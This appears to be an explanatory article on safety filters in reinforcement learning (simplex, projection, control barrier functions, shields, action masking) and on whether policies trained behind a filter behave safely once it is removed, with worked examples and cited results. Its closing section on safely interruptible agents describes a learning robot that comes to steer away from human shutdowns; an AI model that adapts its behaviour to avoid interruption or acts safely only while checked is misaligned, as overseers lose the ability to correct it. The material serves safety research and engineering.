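# What reinforcement learning policies learn under a safety filter, and what happens when the filter is removed

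## Safety filters in the training loop

A safety filter checks every command from a controller before the machine carries it out, lets the safe ones through and blocks or replaces the rest. Aviation engineers call this run time assurance and have developed it over several decades. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

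In reinforcement learning, the controller is a program that improves by trial and error. A safety filter prevents accidents, but it also changes the experience the program learns from. A program trained with a filter may end up safe on its own or safe only while the filter is on, and anyone who plans to remove the filter needs to know which is the case.

### The learning loop

A small wheeled robot that has to reach a goal past a wall can illustrate the standard account of reinforcement learning, which Bista (2026) sets out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Learning proceeds in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent (the robot's decision-making software) receives the state, which here includes position, speed and distance to the wall. It then outputs an action, here an acceleration. The environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number that scores the result. The designer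 chooses the reward, and for this robot might add a little for progress toward the goal, add more for arrival, and subtract something for hitting the wall. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network.

Training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an arrival bonus of 10 on the third step from now is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The return matters here because the way around the wall may begin with a few moves away from the goal, which lose reward immediately but gain it back later.

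Nobody gives the agent the right action as a label, so it has to explore. In one simple scheme, the agent takes a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the best action it knows. Near a wall, some of those random actions cause crashes.

Most methods also learn a value function, which estimates how good an action is before all its consequences have occurred. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses the first action too. The network that estimates these values is called the critic, and the network that holds the policy is called the actor. The critic learns by shifting its estimate Q(s, a) toward r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward received plus its discounted estimate for the next step. If the robot hits the wall and loses 10 points, the next updates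 lower Q for the last action before the impact, and later updates pass the loss back to the actions that brought the robot there. The actor shifts toward actions with high Q estimates.

When a safety filter is present, the action that reaches the environment may not be the one the policy selected, so it matters whose actions a method can learn from. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines on-policy methods as those that need actions selected by the current policy, and off-policy methods as those that can use actions from any source, including human demonstrations. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps, makes the actions that did better than expected more probable, and then collects a fresh batch. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy. It stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and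 updates its actor and critic on random samples from that buffer. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes the buffer as a sliding window that drops its oldest entries as new ones come in. One system can use both kinds of learning. In *FAITH* (2026), PPO trains the policy that performs the task, while the networks behind the safety filter learn off-policy from a buffer.

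### What counts as safe

With a filter in the loop, every step involves two actions. The policy outputs a proposed action, and the environment receives the executed action. A step at which the filter changes the proposed action is an intervention.

A filter that only checked whether the robot had hit a wall would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet violated a constraint, but no available action can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains all states that currently violate no constraint, from the safe set, a smaller region in which the controller can keep the system indefinitely.

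For the robot the safe set follows from school physics. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed toward it, and let the motors speed up or slow down by at most 1 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/2 metres. The robot is safe as long as v² ≤ 2d, or, written as a function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set,

h = 2d − v² ≥ 0 (while the robot moves toward the wall).

Hobbs and colleagues derive the same function for a spacecraft approaching an object. For most real machines, the boundary of the safe set is harder to write down, and finding a large safe set is often the hardest part of building a filter.

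### Simplex, projection and barrier filters

A simplex filter has a fixed backup controller in reserve. It predicts where the proposed action would lead and switches to the backup if the answer is outside the safe set:

executed action = proposed action, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; backup action, otherwise.

The robot's natural backup is full braking. If there is no formula for the safe set, the filter can use simulation. It applies the proposed action in a model, lets the backup controller drive the model from there, and accepts the action only if the simulated recovery stays safe. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) use this version for a pendulum in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training…*, with simulated recoveries of up to 100 steps. A simplex filter switches abruptly between policy and backup, and near the boundary of the safe set it can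 flip back and forth, which wears out actuators.

A projection filter changes the proposal as little as it can. Among all actions that count as safe in the current state, it executes the one closest to the proposed action:

executed action = the safe u that minimises ‖u − proposed action‖².

The loosest definition counts an action as safe if the next state is still in the safe set. This allows the robot to drive at full speed to the edge of the set and brake with full force from there on.

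A control barrier function (CBF) gives a more gradual answer. It is a function h like the one above, with a limit on how fast it may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant that the engineer picks. Far inside the safe set h is large, so the condition allows a fast approach to the boundary. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of decrease shrinks with it, and at h = 0 it is zero. If h always fell at the maximum permitted rate it would decay exponentially and never turn negative. A CBF filter is a projection filter that uses this condition as its test of safety.

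For the robot, ḣ = −2v(1 + u), where u is the acceleration. With α = 1, the condition becomes 1 + u ≤ h/(2v). The table shows three moments when the robot is moving at 1 m/s and the policy proposes full throttle (u = +1). The simplex and the plain projection filter look ahead one 0.1-second step.

| Distance to wall | h | Simplex filter executes | Plain projection filter executes | CBF filter executes |
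|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 3.0 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 0.6 m | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At two metres, only the CBF filter intervenes. At 0.6 metres, the simplex filter applies full braking, while the plain projection filter lets the robot coast until the last point at which it can still brake in time. A larger α would make the CBF filter act later and more sharply. With α = 5, it would allow full throttle at two metres and brake at −0.5 at 0.6 metres.

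Machines that move in several directions need the vector form. When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, ḣ is linear in the action too, and the CBF condition reduces to a single inequality a·u ≥ b. The filter then solves a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints:

minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² subject to a·u ≥ b,

where u_prop is the proposed action. With several constraints this takes a numerical solver at every step. With one constraint there is a closed-form answer, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use in *CBF-RL* to keep training fast across thousands of parallel simulations. If a·u_prop ≥ b, the proposal passes. Otherwise

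executed action = u_prop + (b − a·u_prop) a/‖a‖².

Their navigation task is close to the running example. A disc-shaped robot moves on a square floor with obstacles and walls, its action is a velocity, and h is the gap between the robot's edge and the nearest obstacle or wall. Here a is the gradient of h, a vector pointing away from the nearest hazard, and b = −αh. Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from a wall on its right, α is 2, and the policy proposes 1.5 m/s to the right and 0.4 m/s forward. Then a = (−1, 0), b = −1 and a·u_prop = −1.5, which is 0.5 too low. The filter reduces the speed toward the wall to 1.0 m/s and leaves the forward speed at 0.4 m/s.

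The action has to appear in ḣ. For a robot that commands acceleration, h cannot be just the distance to the wall, because acceleration changes distance only through speed. This is why the braking example needed v² in h. The condition also assumes continuous time, while simulators advance in discrete steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error vanishes as the step shrinks, and regard steps of up to about 0.01 seconds as short enough.

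Computer scientists developed a similar device from formal verification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a formal safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in Communications of the ACM, explains that the computation works backward from the set of forbidden states. It adds every state from which the environment could force the agent into the set, whatever the agent did, and repeats until there are no more to add. The shield then rules out any action that could lead into this set. In preemptive shielding, the shield removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. In post-posed shielding, the policy chooses freely and the shield replaces an unsafe choice. The simplex, projection and CBF filters described above are all post-posed, and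 the placement affects what the policy learns.

### Four combinations of training and deployment

An engineer can use a filter during training, at deployment, in both phases or in neither. With no filter in either phase, the robot is an ordinary reinforcement learner, and its only protection is what it has learned from the collision penalty.

Some methods train the policy without a filter, usually in simulation, and add the filter only at deployment. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) contrasts such execution-time filters with methods that build safety into training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) attributes undesired behaviour and lost performance to training the policy separately from the filter. According to earlier studies cited in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety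 Filtering* (2025), a policy with no information about its filter may repeatedly propose the same unsafe actions.

Using the filter in both training and deployment removes the mismatch. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the training filter on its robots at deployment, so that the policy learns to work with it and to avoid needless overrides.

The remaining combination is to train with the filter and deploy without it. Yang and colleagues aim for this. They want the policy to learn the constraint so that the filter can be removed. A hidden reliance on the filter does the most damage in this combination, but the same problem can occur in a system that was supposed to keep its filter, if the filter fails after deployment.

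### Why train with a filter and deploy without one

One reason to filter during training is that exploration can cause damage or injury. Hamilton and colleagues give the example of an industrial arm that could damage itself or its surroundings, or hurt nearby workers, while it learns to place objects. Training on hardware may be impossible without a filter.

In simulation, a crash only wastes time, so the reason to train with a filter is faster learning. A robot that keeps hitting the wall spends much of its training on episodes that end early. A filter prevents these crashes, so the robot gathers more experience of states that lead to the goal. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that this helps most when rewards are sparse. But a filter that overwrites the policy's actions can also slow exploration, so it may not speed up learning overall.

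The reasons for leaving the filter out later are mostly practical. It takes computing time at every control step, and onboard computers are often weak. Hobbs and colleagues list size, weight, power, vibration and radiation tolerance among the limits on these computers. They add that a filter increases cost, adds parts that can fail, requires more evidence for certification and creates a larger target for cyberattacks.

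Sensors are another obstacle, because a real robot often cannot evaluate h exactly. A simulator can, since it has the exact position of everything. When Yang and colleagues train a humanoid to climb stairs, their barrier function is the distance from the swinging foot to the next stair riser. The physical robot senses only its own joints and motion, not the terrain, so it could not compute that distance for a filter. Even when a robot has the necessary sensors, noise in the state estimate makes an explicit filter harder to run.

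The filter may also lack the model it needs. Most of the filters above predict what an action will do, and a shield cannot be built without a formal model of the environment. An engineer may have a model of the training environment but not of the place where the robot will work. Hobbs and colleagues stress that guarantees do not hold when the model differs much from reality. A filter with the wrong model may block safe actions and allow unsafe ones.

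### Dependence and the on/off test

Hamilton and colleagues define an agent as dependent on its filter if it needs the filter to behave safely and successfully during deployment. Their test freezes the trained policy so that it no longer learns, runs it on the task many times with the filter on and many times with it off, and compares return and success rate. If the results are good and similar in both conditions, the policy is independent. If they are good with the filter on but fall markedly with it off, the policy is dependent. If they are poor in both, the policy has failed to learn the task, and the test provides little information about dependence.

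A sound filter prevents collisions whatever the policy proposes, so the robot's collision record with the filter on doesn't show whether the policy would avoid collisions by itself. Testing that requires running the policy with the filter off.

For a fair comparison, both sets of runs must begin from the same range of starting states. Hamilton and colleagues report that some published comparisons gave the safety method easier starts than its rival, and that almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared once they corrected this and similar inconsistencies. A run should also end at a crash, because otherwise a robot that hit the wall, bounced off and reached the goal might count as a success. Training is random, so two policies from the same set-up can differ, and a comparison needs more than one policy from each. Hamilton and colleagues train ten per set-up from different random seeds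 and evaluate each final policy 100 times.

The test measures the size of the gap but doesn't identify its cause. With the filter off, the robot may hit the wall because its policy still proposes full throttle near it, which was never penalized in training. Or it may drift into a fast, close approach that the filter had always prevented, where the policy has no experience.

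## Preemptive and post-posed shields

Whether the filter acts before or after the policy chooses an action partly determines whether the policy keeps proposing full throttle near the wall. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both arrangements and build the shield the same way for each until the last step.

### From specification to shield

Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and must learn to keep energy use low without knowing how consumption depends on the water level. The engineer knows only that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, that a closed valve lets in none, and that up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

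The engineer first writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". One of the valve rules reads

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A program translates the formulas into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one step at a time and enters an error state at the first violation. The automaton must track how long ago the valve switched, because the water level doesn't contain that information.

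The engineer also supplies a second automaton, the abstraction, which lists how the tank's level can change under each valve setting. It leaves out energy use and needs no probabilities, but it has to include every change in level that could occur in the real tank.

The program then combines the two automata into a game. At each step the agent picks a valve setting, and the environment picks any change of level that the abstraction permits. The tank's game has 602 states. The program solves the game by discarding every state from which the environment could force a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of lecture slides by Alechina and Logan, gives a small example with states 0, 1 and 2, where only 2 is unsafe. In state 1 the environment can force a move to 2 whatever the agent does, so the solver discards 1 as well. That leaves state 0, where the only safe action is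 to stay.

The finished shield is a finite-state machine. As the real system runs, the shield tracks the game and computes which actions keep it inside the remaining states. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flowed out. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could make that action lead to a violation.

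The construction has two weaknesses. According to Alechina and Logan, the size of the shield can grow double-exponentially with the length of the formula. And if the real tank does something the abstraction excludes, the construction treats the game as won from then on, so the shield stops restricting the agent when the abstraction has failed. They call this choice debatable.

### Before or after the choice

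A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the agent faces an ordinary learning problem with fewer actions in some states. The agent always executes the action it proposes, so it is clear which action earned the reward. The learning algorithm must handle a set of allowed actions that changes from step to step, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that PPO and deep Q-learning both have versions that do. The agent may also need the shield's internal state as an input. For example, when the tank is half full, whether the agent may close the valve depends on when the valve last switched.

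A post-posed shield replaces unsafe actions after the agent chooses them. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, such as its top three. The shield executes the first safe action on the list, and picks one from outside the list only if every listed action is unsafe.

Alshiekh and colleagues offer two ways for the agent to learn from an action that the shield rejected. It can assign the action a punishment, or it can assign it the reward that the substitute earned. Under the second option, the agent learns to value an unsafe action as highly as its safe replacement, so the best policy it can find may well include the unsafe action. Punishment teaches the agent that the action is bad, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude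 that under either option, a post-posed shield has to stay on after training.

Punishment also hurt performance in one of their experiments, in which a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while another agent circled the centre. Only the robot that submitted a ranking of three actions and received no punishment found the shortest route. Robots that submitted a single action, or that received punishments, settled on worse routes. The grid was small, but the result suggests that a signal meant to make the policy safer can make it worse at the task.

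### What a mask leaves untrained

Under preemptive shielding, the policy never takes an unsafe action during training, so it gets no feedback on unsafe actions. This may not prepare it well for acting without the shield.

For a policy with a fixed list of actions, the last layer of the network outputs one score per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

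π(a) = exp(l_a) / Σ_b exp(l_b).

A mask replaces the logit of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, making its probability practically zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows that this also sets the gradient for those logits to zero. The gradient is the direction in which an update moves the logits. In the paper's example, four actions have equal logits, and the agent picks the first and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). With the third action masked, it is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The paper proves that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy, so the mask doesn't distort learning among the allowed actions.

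The robot from the previous section shows what happens to forbidden actions. It can brake, coast or use full throttle, and it is 0.6 metres from the wall, moving at 1 m/s. Coasting for another tenth of a second is safe, but full throttle is not. The logits start at 0 for braking, 0 for coasting and 2 for throttle, which is high because throttle earns high reward on open floor. Without a mask, the policy would choose throttle 78.7% of the time. With throttle masked, it brakes or coasts with equal probability. If the robot brakes and does better than expected, the update raises the braking logit in proportion to 0.5, lowers the coasting logit by the same amount, and leaves the throttle logit unchanged. The table shows the probabilities if, after many updates, braking has reached 1.5 and coasting −1.5, along with those of a second policy whose throttle logit started at −2.

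| Action | Mask on, either policy | Mask lifted, throttle logit 2 | Mask lifted, throttle logit −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 95.3% | 37.1% | 92.6% |
| Coast | 4.7% | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| Full throttle | 0% | 61.1% | 2.8% |

The two policies behave identically and earn the same rewards while the mask is on, so the training record does not distinguish them. When the mask is removed, one accelerates toward the wall most of the time and the other hardly ever does.

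In a real network, updates made in other states would also shift the throttle logit near the wall, because the same weights produce the logits for every state. Updates on open floor favour throttle, so they probably raise its logit near the wall, where it should fall. Q-learning with a mask has the same gap. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes the agent as using only allowed actions, both when it explores and when it estimates the value of the next state, so no update targets the value of full throttle near the wall.

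Overwriting an action can strengthen the policy's preference for it. Suppose the policy starts with the same logits but no mask, and a post-posed shield brakes whenever the policy proposes throttle. Braking earns 1, coasting earns 0, and the agent credits throttle with the reward for the substituted action, so throttle also earns 1. Because the policy proposes throttle so often, the average update raises the throttle logit about seven times as fast as the braking logit. The policy becomes more committed to the forbidden action, with no loss of reward while the shield is on.

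Masked logits can be trained if the agent chooses its action with the mask on but computes the gradient as if there were no mask. In the robot's starting position, a braking step that goes better than expected then lowers the throttle logit in proportion to 0.79, and one that goes worse than expected raises it by the same rule. Huang and Ontañón tested this variant, which they call naive masking, and its final returns were mostly close to those of ordinary masking. But the policy changed far more from one update to the next, and on their largest map naive masking needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, against 18% for ordinary masking. They did not evaluate these agents with the mask removed, so it is unknown whether the extra gradient would have helped there.

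### Removing the mask after training

Huang and Ontañón did run that test on agents trained with ordinary masking. They used μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which a worker harvests resources and carries them back to a base, for one point each time. At every step the agent selects a cell on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two cells hold a unit it can command, so most selections are invalid. The mask covered the choice of unit and attack target, but not the other parts of an order. They trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes, with four random seeds each, and then evaluated them without the mask in games of at most 200 steps.

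| Map | Chance that a random selection is valid | Return, mask on | Return, mask removed | Invalid selections per game, mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

The agents kept 84% of their return on the smallest map and 43% on the two largest. On the largest map, assuming games ran to full length, roughly a quarter of selections were valid and the rest were wasted. Random selection would succeed about once in 288 attempts, so training had evidently raised the useful cells above many of the untouched ones, as in the last column of the robot's table.

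Huang and Ontañón also trained agents without a mask and deducted points for invalid actions. They write that agents trained with a mask did significantly better than these penalised agents, even after the mask was removed. This holds on the three larger maps, where no penalised agent averaged more than 1 point. On the smallest map, however, agents trained with a deduction of 0.01 had a return of 40, compared with 33.5 for the agents whose mask was removed. Most of the penalised agents on the larger maps selected almost no invalid actions but had not learned the task. The agents trained with a mask had learned it, along with some of the rules about which actions are valid.

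In this test, an invalid action breaks the rules of a game and only wastes a step, so an agent can select 64 of them and still score 33.5. A robot that chose full throttle near a wall would crash before it could do so 64 times, so the drop in return probably understates the effect of removing a safety mask.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared three kinds of filter on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. One filter, which they call masking, is preemptive. The other two, projection and replacement, are post-posed. Projection works as described earlier, while replacement executes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one, either a random action or the output of a failsafe controller. They trained with five algorithms and ten random seeds for each combination.

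Masking works differently when actions are continuous, because unsafe actions can't be removed from a list one by one. Krasowski and colleagues instead compress the full range of actions into the safe range. If the robot's acceleration can run from −1 to 1 and only −0.4 to 0.4 is safe, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Removing the mask would change the scale of every output in that state, including those that used to produce harmless actions. The method also requires the two ranges to have the same centre, which rules out many situations, such as a robot near a wall that may brake hard but not accelerate.

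All three filters (random replacement, projection, and masking) prevented every safety violation. Averaged over the algorithms, random replacement earned the highest reward on the quadrotor and intervened much less than projection. The difference in interventions persisted after training, in test flights with the filter still on. Projection changed 52% of the actions proposed by SAC policies, while random replacement changed 5%. For PPO with continuous actions, projection changed 47% and random replacement 23%. (The intervention rate for masking is defined differently and isn't comparable.) These policies learned from their proposed actions and received no penalty for interventions. Adding a constant penalty for interventions raised average reward and lowered the intervention rate for both replacement and projection.

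Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection intervenes so often partly because it puts the system at the edge of what is safe, where few safe actions remain for the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row leave even fewer. Another likely reason is that projection executes an action close to the one the policy proposed. A random substitute disrupts what the policy was doing, which discourages unsafe proposals even without an explicit penalty.

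A policy whose proposals need correcting half the time has not learned the constraint. A low correction rate is weaker evidence that the policy has learned it, because the rate counts unsafe proposals only in the states that the system visits with the filter on. Krasowski and colleagues did not switch the filters off after training, but they also trained policies with no filter, and the results depended heavily on the algorithm. On the quadrotor, PPO with discrete actions had no violations in the final test flights, while SAC, TD3 (another off-policy method) and PPO with continuous actions were in violation about 95% of the time.

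### Shields with a risk threshold

The tank's shield forbids any action that could lead to a violation. Where wind or a slippery floor makes some risk unavoidable, that rule may leave the agent no action at all. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a toolkit that uses probabilities instead. The engineer supplies a probabilistic model of the environment, a safety property and a threshold. For each action in each state, the program computes the risk, which is the probability of a later violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below the threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky action.

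An engineer can then attach the shield to a standard training environment in either arrangement with a few lines of Python. The preemptive version outputs a mask and needs an algorithm that accepts one. The post-posed version works with any algorithm, and the engineer chooses what replaces an unsafe action: a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. The toolkit has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small problems.

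The threshold also affects which parts of the environment the agent explores during training. In an experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone flew among buildings in wind that blew it off course 5% of the time. With a threshold of zero, it learned to take a long detour around the buildings. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it learned to fly between them, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with a zero threshold or no shield. A drone that takes the detour gets little experience of flying between the buildings, so its policy is of little use if it ends up there without a shield.

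The threshold applies to each decision separately and doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose one action carries a 10% chance of disaster and another carries none. A shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always take the safe action afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action four times in a row has a 34% chance of disaster.

Pranger and Könighofer tested preemptive shields on two small grids. On the first, slippery tiles next to lava moved the agent sideways with probability 0.1. Agents shielded with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 reached a high reward early and rarely fell in. They still lost a point for the occasional fall, so their policies received some feedback about the danger. Unshielded agents learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. On the second grid, an adversary patrolled a fixed route, but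 the shield allowed for any move it might make, and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent's policy therefore received no feedback about the danger. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal, and Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to it not having to discover how to avoid the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively. Neither experiment included a run with the shield removed.

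## Which action the learner is credited with

When a post-posed filter overrides a proposed action, the learning algorithm has two actions, the proposed one and the executed one, but only one reward. The programmer must choose which action to store with that reward, and that choice determines what the policy can learn about the actions the filter blocks.

### Four ways to record an override

Suppose a robot stands beside a ledge and has two actions. "Forward" takes it over the edge, for a reward of −100. "Turn" is safe and earns a reward of 1. The run ends after either action. The filter changes every "forward" into "turn". At first the policy proposes "forward" 80% of the time, so in 100 runs the filter intervenes about 80 times. The robot turns in all 100 runs and earns 1 each time.

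Krasowski and colleagues list four kinds of record that an algorithm can learn from in this setting. The table shows the values it would learn, with a penalty c subtracted in the two versions that include one.

| Record stored after an override | Learned value of "forward" | Learned value of "turn" |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, reward 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Executed action, reward 1 | no data | 1 |
| Proposed action, reward 1 − c | 1 − c | 1 |
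| Two records: executed action with 1, proposed action with 1 − c | 1 − c | 1 |
| *True values without the filter* | *−100* | *1* |

Storing the proposed action makes the two actions look equally good, an effect that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. How this changes the policy depends on the algorithm. SAC favours randomness among equally good actions, so it would propose "forward" half the time. The rewards would not push PPO away from its initial 80%. Treating the actions as equal is correct if the filter stays on permanently, because "forward" then earns 1. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who keep their filter after training, describe the algorithm as operating in a protected environment instead of the true one.

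A penalty of c makes "forward" worth exactly c less than "turn". With c = 2, "forward" is worth −1 and "turn" is worth 1, so a policy that maximises value will turn. The gap depends on the engineer's choice of c, not on the 100 points that a fall would lose. The two-record version learns the same values from more data. After the first 100 visits, it has 100 records of "turn", while the version that stores only penalised proposals has 20.

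Storing the executed action accurately records what happened. Bista recommends it for the critic, which would otherwise assign outcomes to actions the environment never received. It also suits off-policy methods, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that the algorithm can then learn from the filter's actions as it would from an expert's.

Storing the executed action suits on-policy methods less well, as Krasowski and colleagues note, because that action didn't come from the current policy. PPO assumes that the actions it trains on did. In the ledge example, "turn" would fill the whole batch, although the policy chose it only a fifth of the time. If the reward for turning varied and one batch did worse than expected, PPO would make "turn" less likely and therefore "forward" more likely, although the robot never tried going forward.

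A table in Krasowski and colleagues' survey lists 17 general-purpose methods that replace or project unsafe actions. Six store the proposed action with a penalty, five store it without one, and two store the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, apply the filter only at deployment, or have no entry for the stored action.

### The value of an action that never runs

When the algorithm stores only executed actions, the data contain no information about how bad "forward" is. If the values are in a table that starts at zero, "forward" stays at zero. In the ledge example this happens to work, because turning is worth 1 and the policy chooses it. But if turning slows the robot down and has a reward of −1, zero is the higher value, so the policy proposes "forward" at every visit. The filter turns the robot each time, so the algorithm updates only the value of "turn", and "forward"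 remains at zero however long training lasts.

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) used FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a 16-square grid of ice with holes in it. They collected training data with a policy meant to stay on safe squares. After training, the values of the unsafe actions were still zero. In the standard game, only reaching the goal earns a reward, so zero is also the lowest possible value and does little harm. With step costs or other negative rewards, zero could be the highest value, which would lead the agent to prefer an unsafe action.

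A neural network has no separate entry for "forward" at the ledge. It extrapolates from other states, and on open floor "forward" may be the best action. Lim and colleagues warn that an algorithm can mistake such unseen actions for safe ones and overestimate them. Their remedy ties the learned policy to the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data:

π(a) ∝ π_b(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where π_b(a) is the probability of the action under the behaviour policy, with a small floor so that it is never zero, and λ sets how strongly the policy stays close to it. Suppose the network extrapolates a value of 3 for "forward" and has correctly learned 1 for "turn". With λ = 1 and no preference between the actions in advance, the policy would go forward 88% of the time. If π_b gives "forward" a probability of 1%, the figure falls to 7%. The formula doesn't correct the false value, and a larger error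 would still get through.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the false value by never looking it up. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, use it for teams of robots that train behind a CBF filter. Their buffer holds both the proposed and the executed action, but the reinforcement-learning updates use only the executed one. The method has three parts:

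- The critic learns Q for executed actions, with r + γV(s′) as its target. It therefore needs no guess about which action comes next.
- V(s) is fitted to the Q-values of executed actions with a lopsided error, which counts an estimate that is too low more heavily than one that is too high. If two actions are equally common and have values of 0 and 10, an ordinary average gives 5. If errors on the low side count nine times as much, V settles at 9, close to the better action.
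- The policy learns to imitate executed actions, with more weight on those whose Q exceeds V. Gadipudi and colleagues add further weight at steps where the filter intervened.

At the ledge, the buffer contains only "turn", so the policy learns the right behaviour by imitation, without learning about the fall. SAC instead moves its actor toward the action its critic rates highest, which may be one that never ran. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute SAC's tendency to overvalue unsafe proposals to action aliasing, in which unsafe proposals lead to the same outcomes as safe ones because the filter corrects them. In their tests, robots trained with SAC collided far more often than those trained with IQL once the filter was off.

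*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a correction to SAC. The buffer again stores both the proposed and executed actions, and the critic trains on the executed one. For the next step, the algorithm samples a proposal from the policy, filters it, and uses the critic's value for the filtered action. The actor's update, however, uses the critic's values for unfiltered proposals, for which the critic may have no data. The method therefore adds a penalty to the actor's loss, equal to a weight times the square of the amount by which the proposal misses the filter's condition a·u ≥ b. The robot that approached a wall at 1.5 m/s in the earlier CBF example missed its condition by 0.5, so its penalty would be 0.25 times the weight. The penalty is computed from the filter's formula, so it requires no bad experience, and it leaves the reward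 unchanged, unlike the deduction c in the table.

### Do learners adapt to being overridden?

Researchers who study human oversight have asked the related question of whether a learning agent that a person sometimes takes control of learns to behave as though that will continue. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the algorithm treats these shutdowns as part of the task, the robot has more reason to stay inside, which its owner did not want.

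They solve this by treating an interruption as a temporary change of policy. The environment stays the same, and the record shows the forced action as if the agent had chosen it. In the ledge example, this corresponds to storing the executed action. They call an algorithm safely interruptible when its policy, despite repeated interruptions, approaches the one that would be best if no interruption ever occurred again.

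Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it values the next step. Q-learning updates its estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), as if the action with the highest estimated value will follow. Sarsa updates toward r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually followed. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two algorithms in a small example with a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to a second state. There it can earn another 1, unless an interruption forces an action that earns 0.

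Without interruptions, moving on is worth 2 and staying forever is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur on at least half the visits to the second state, moving on is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa includes the forced actions in its estimate and learns to stay. Q-learning's estimate uses the value of the best action in the second state, so it learns to move on, which is the right choice once interruptions stop. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses a next action sampled from its own policy instead of the forced one.

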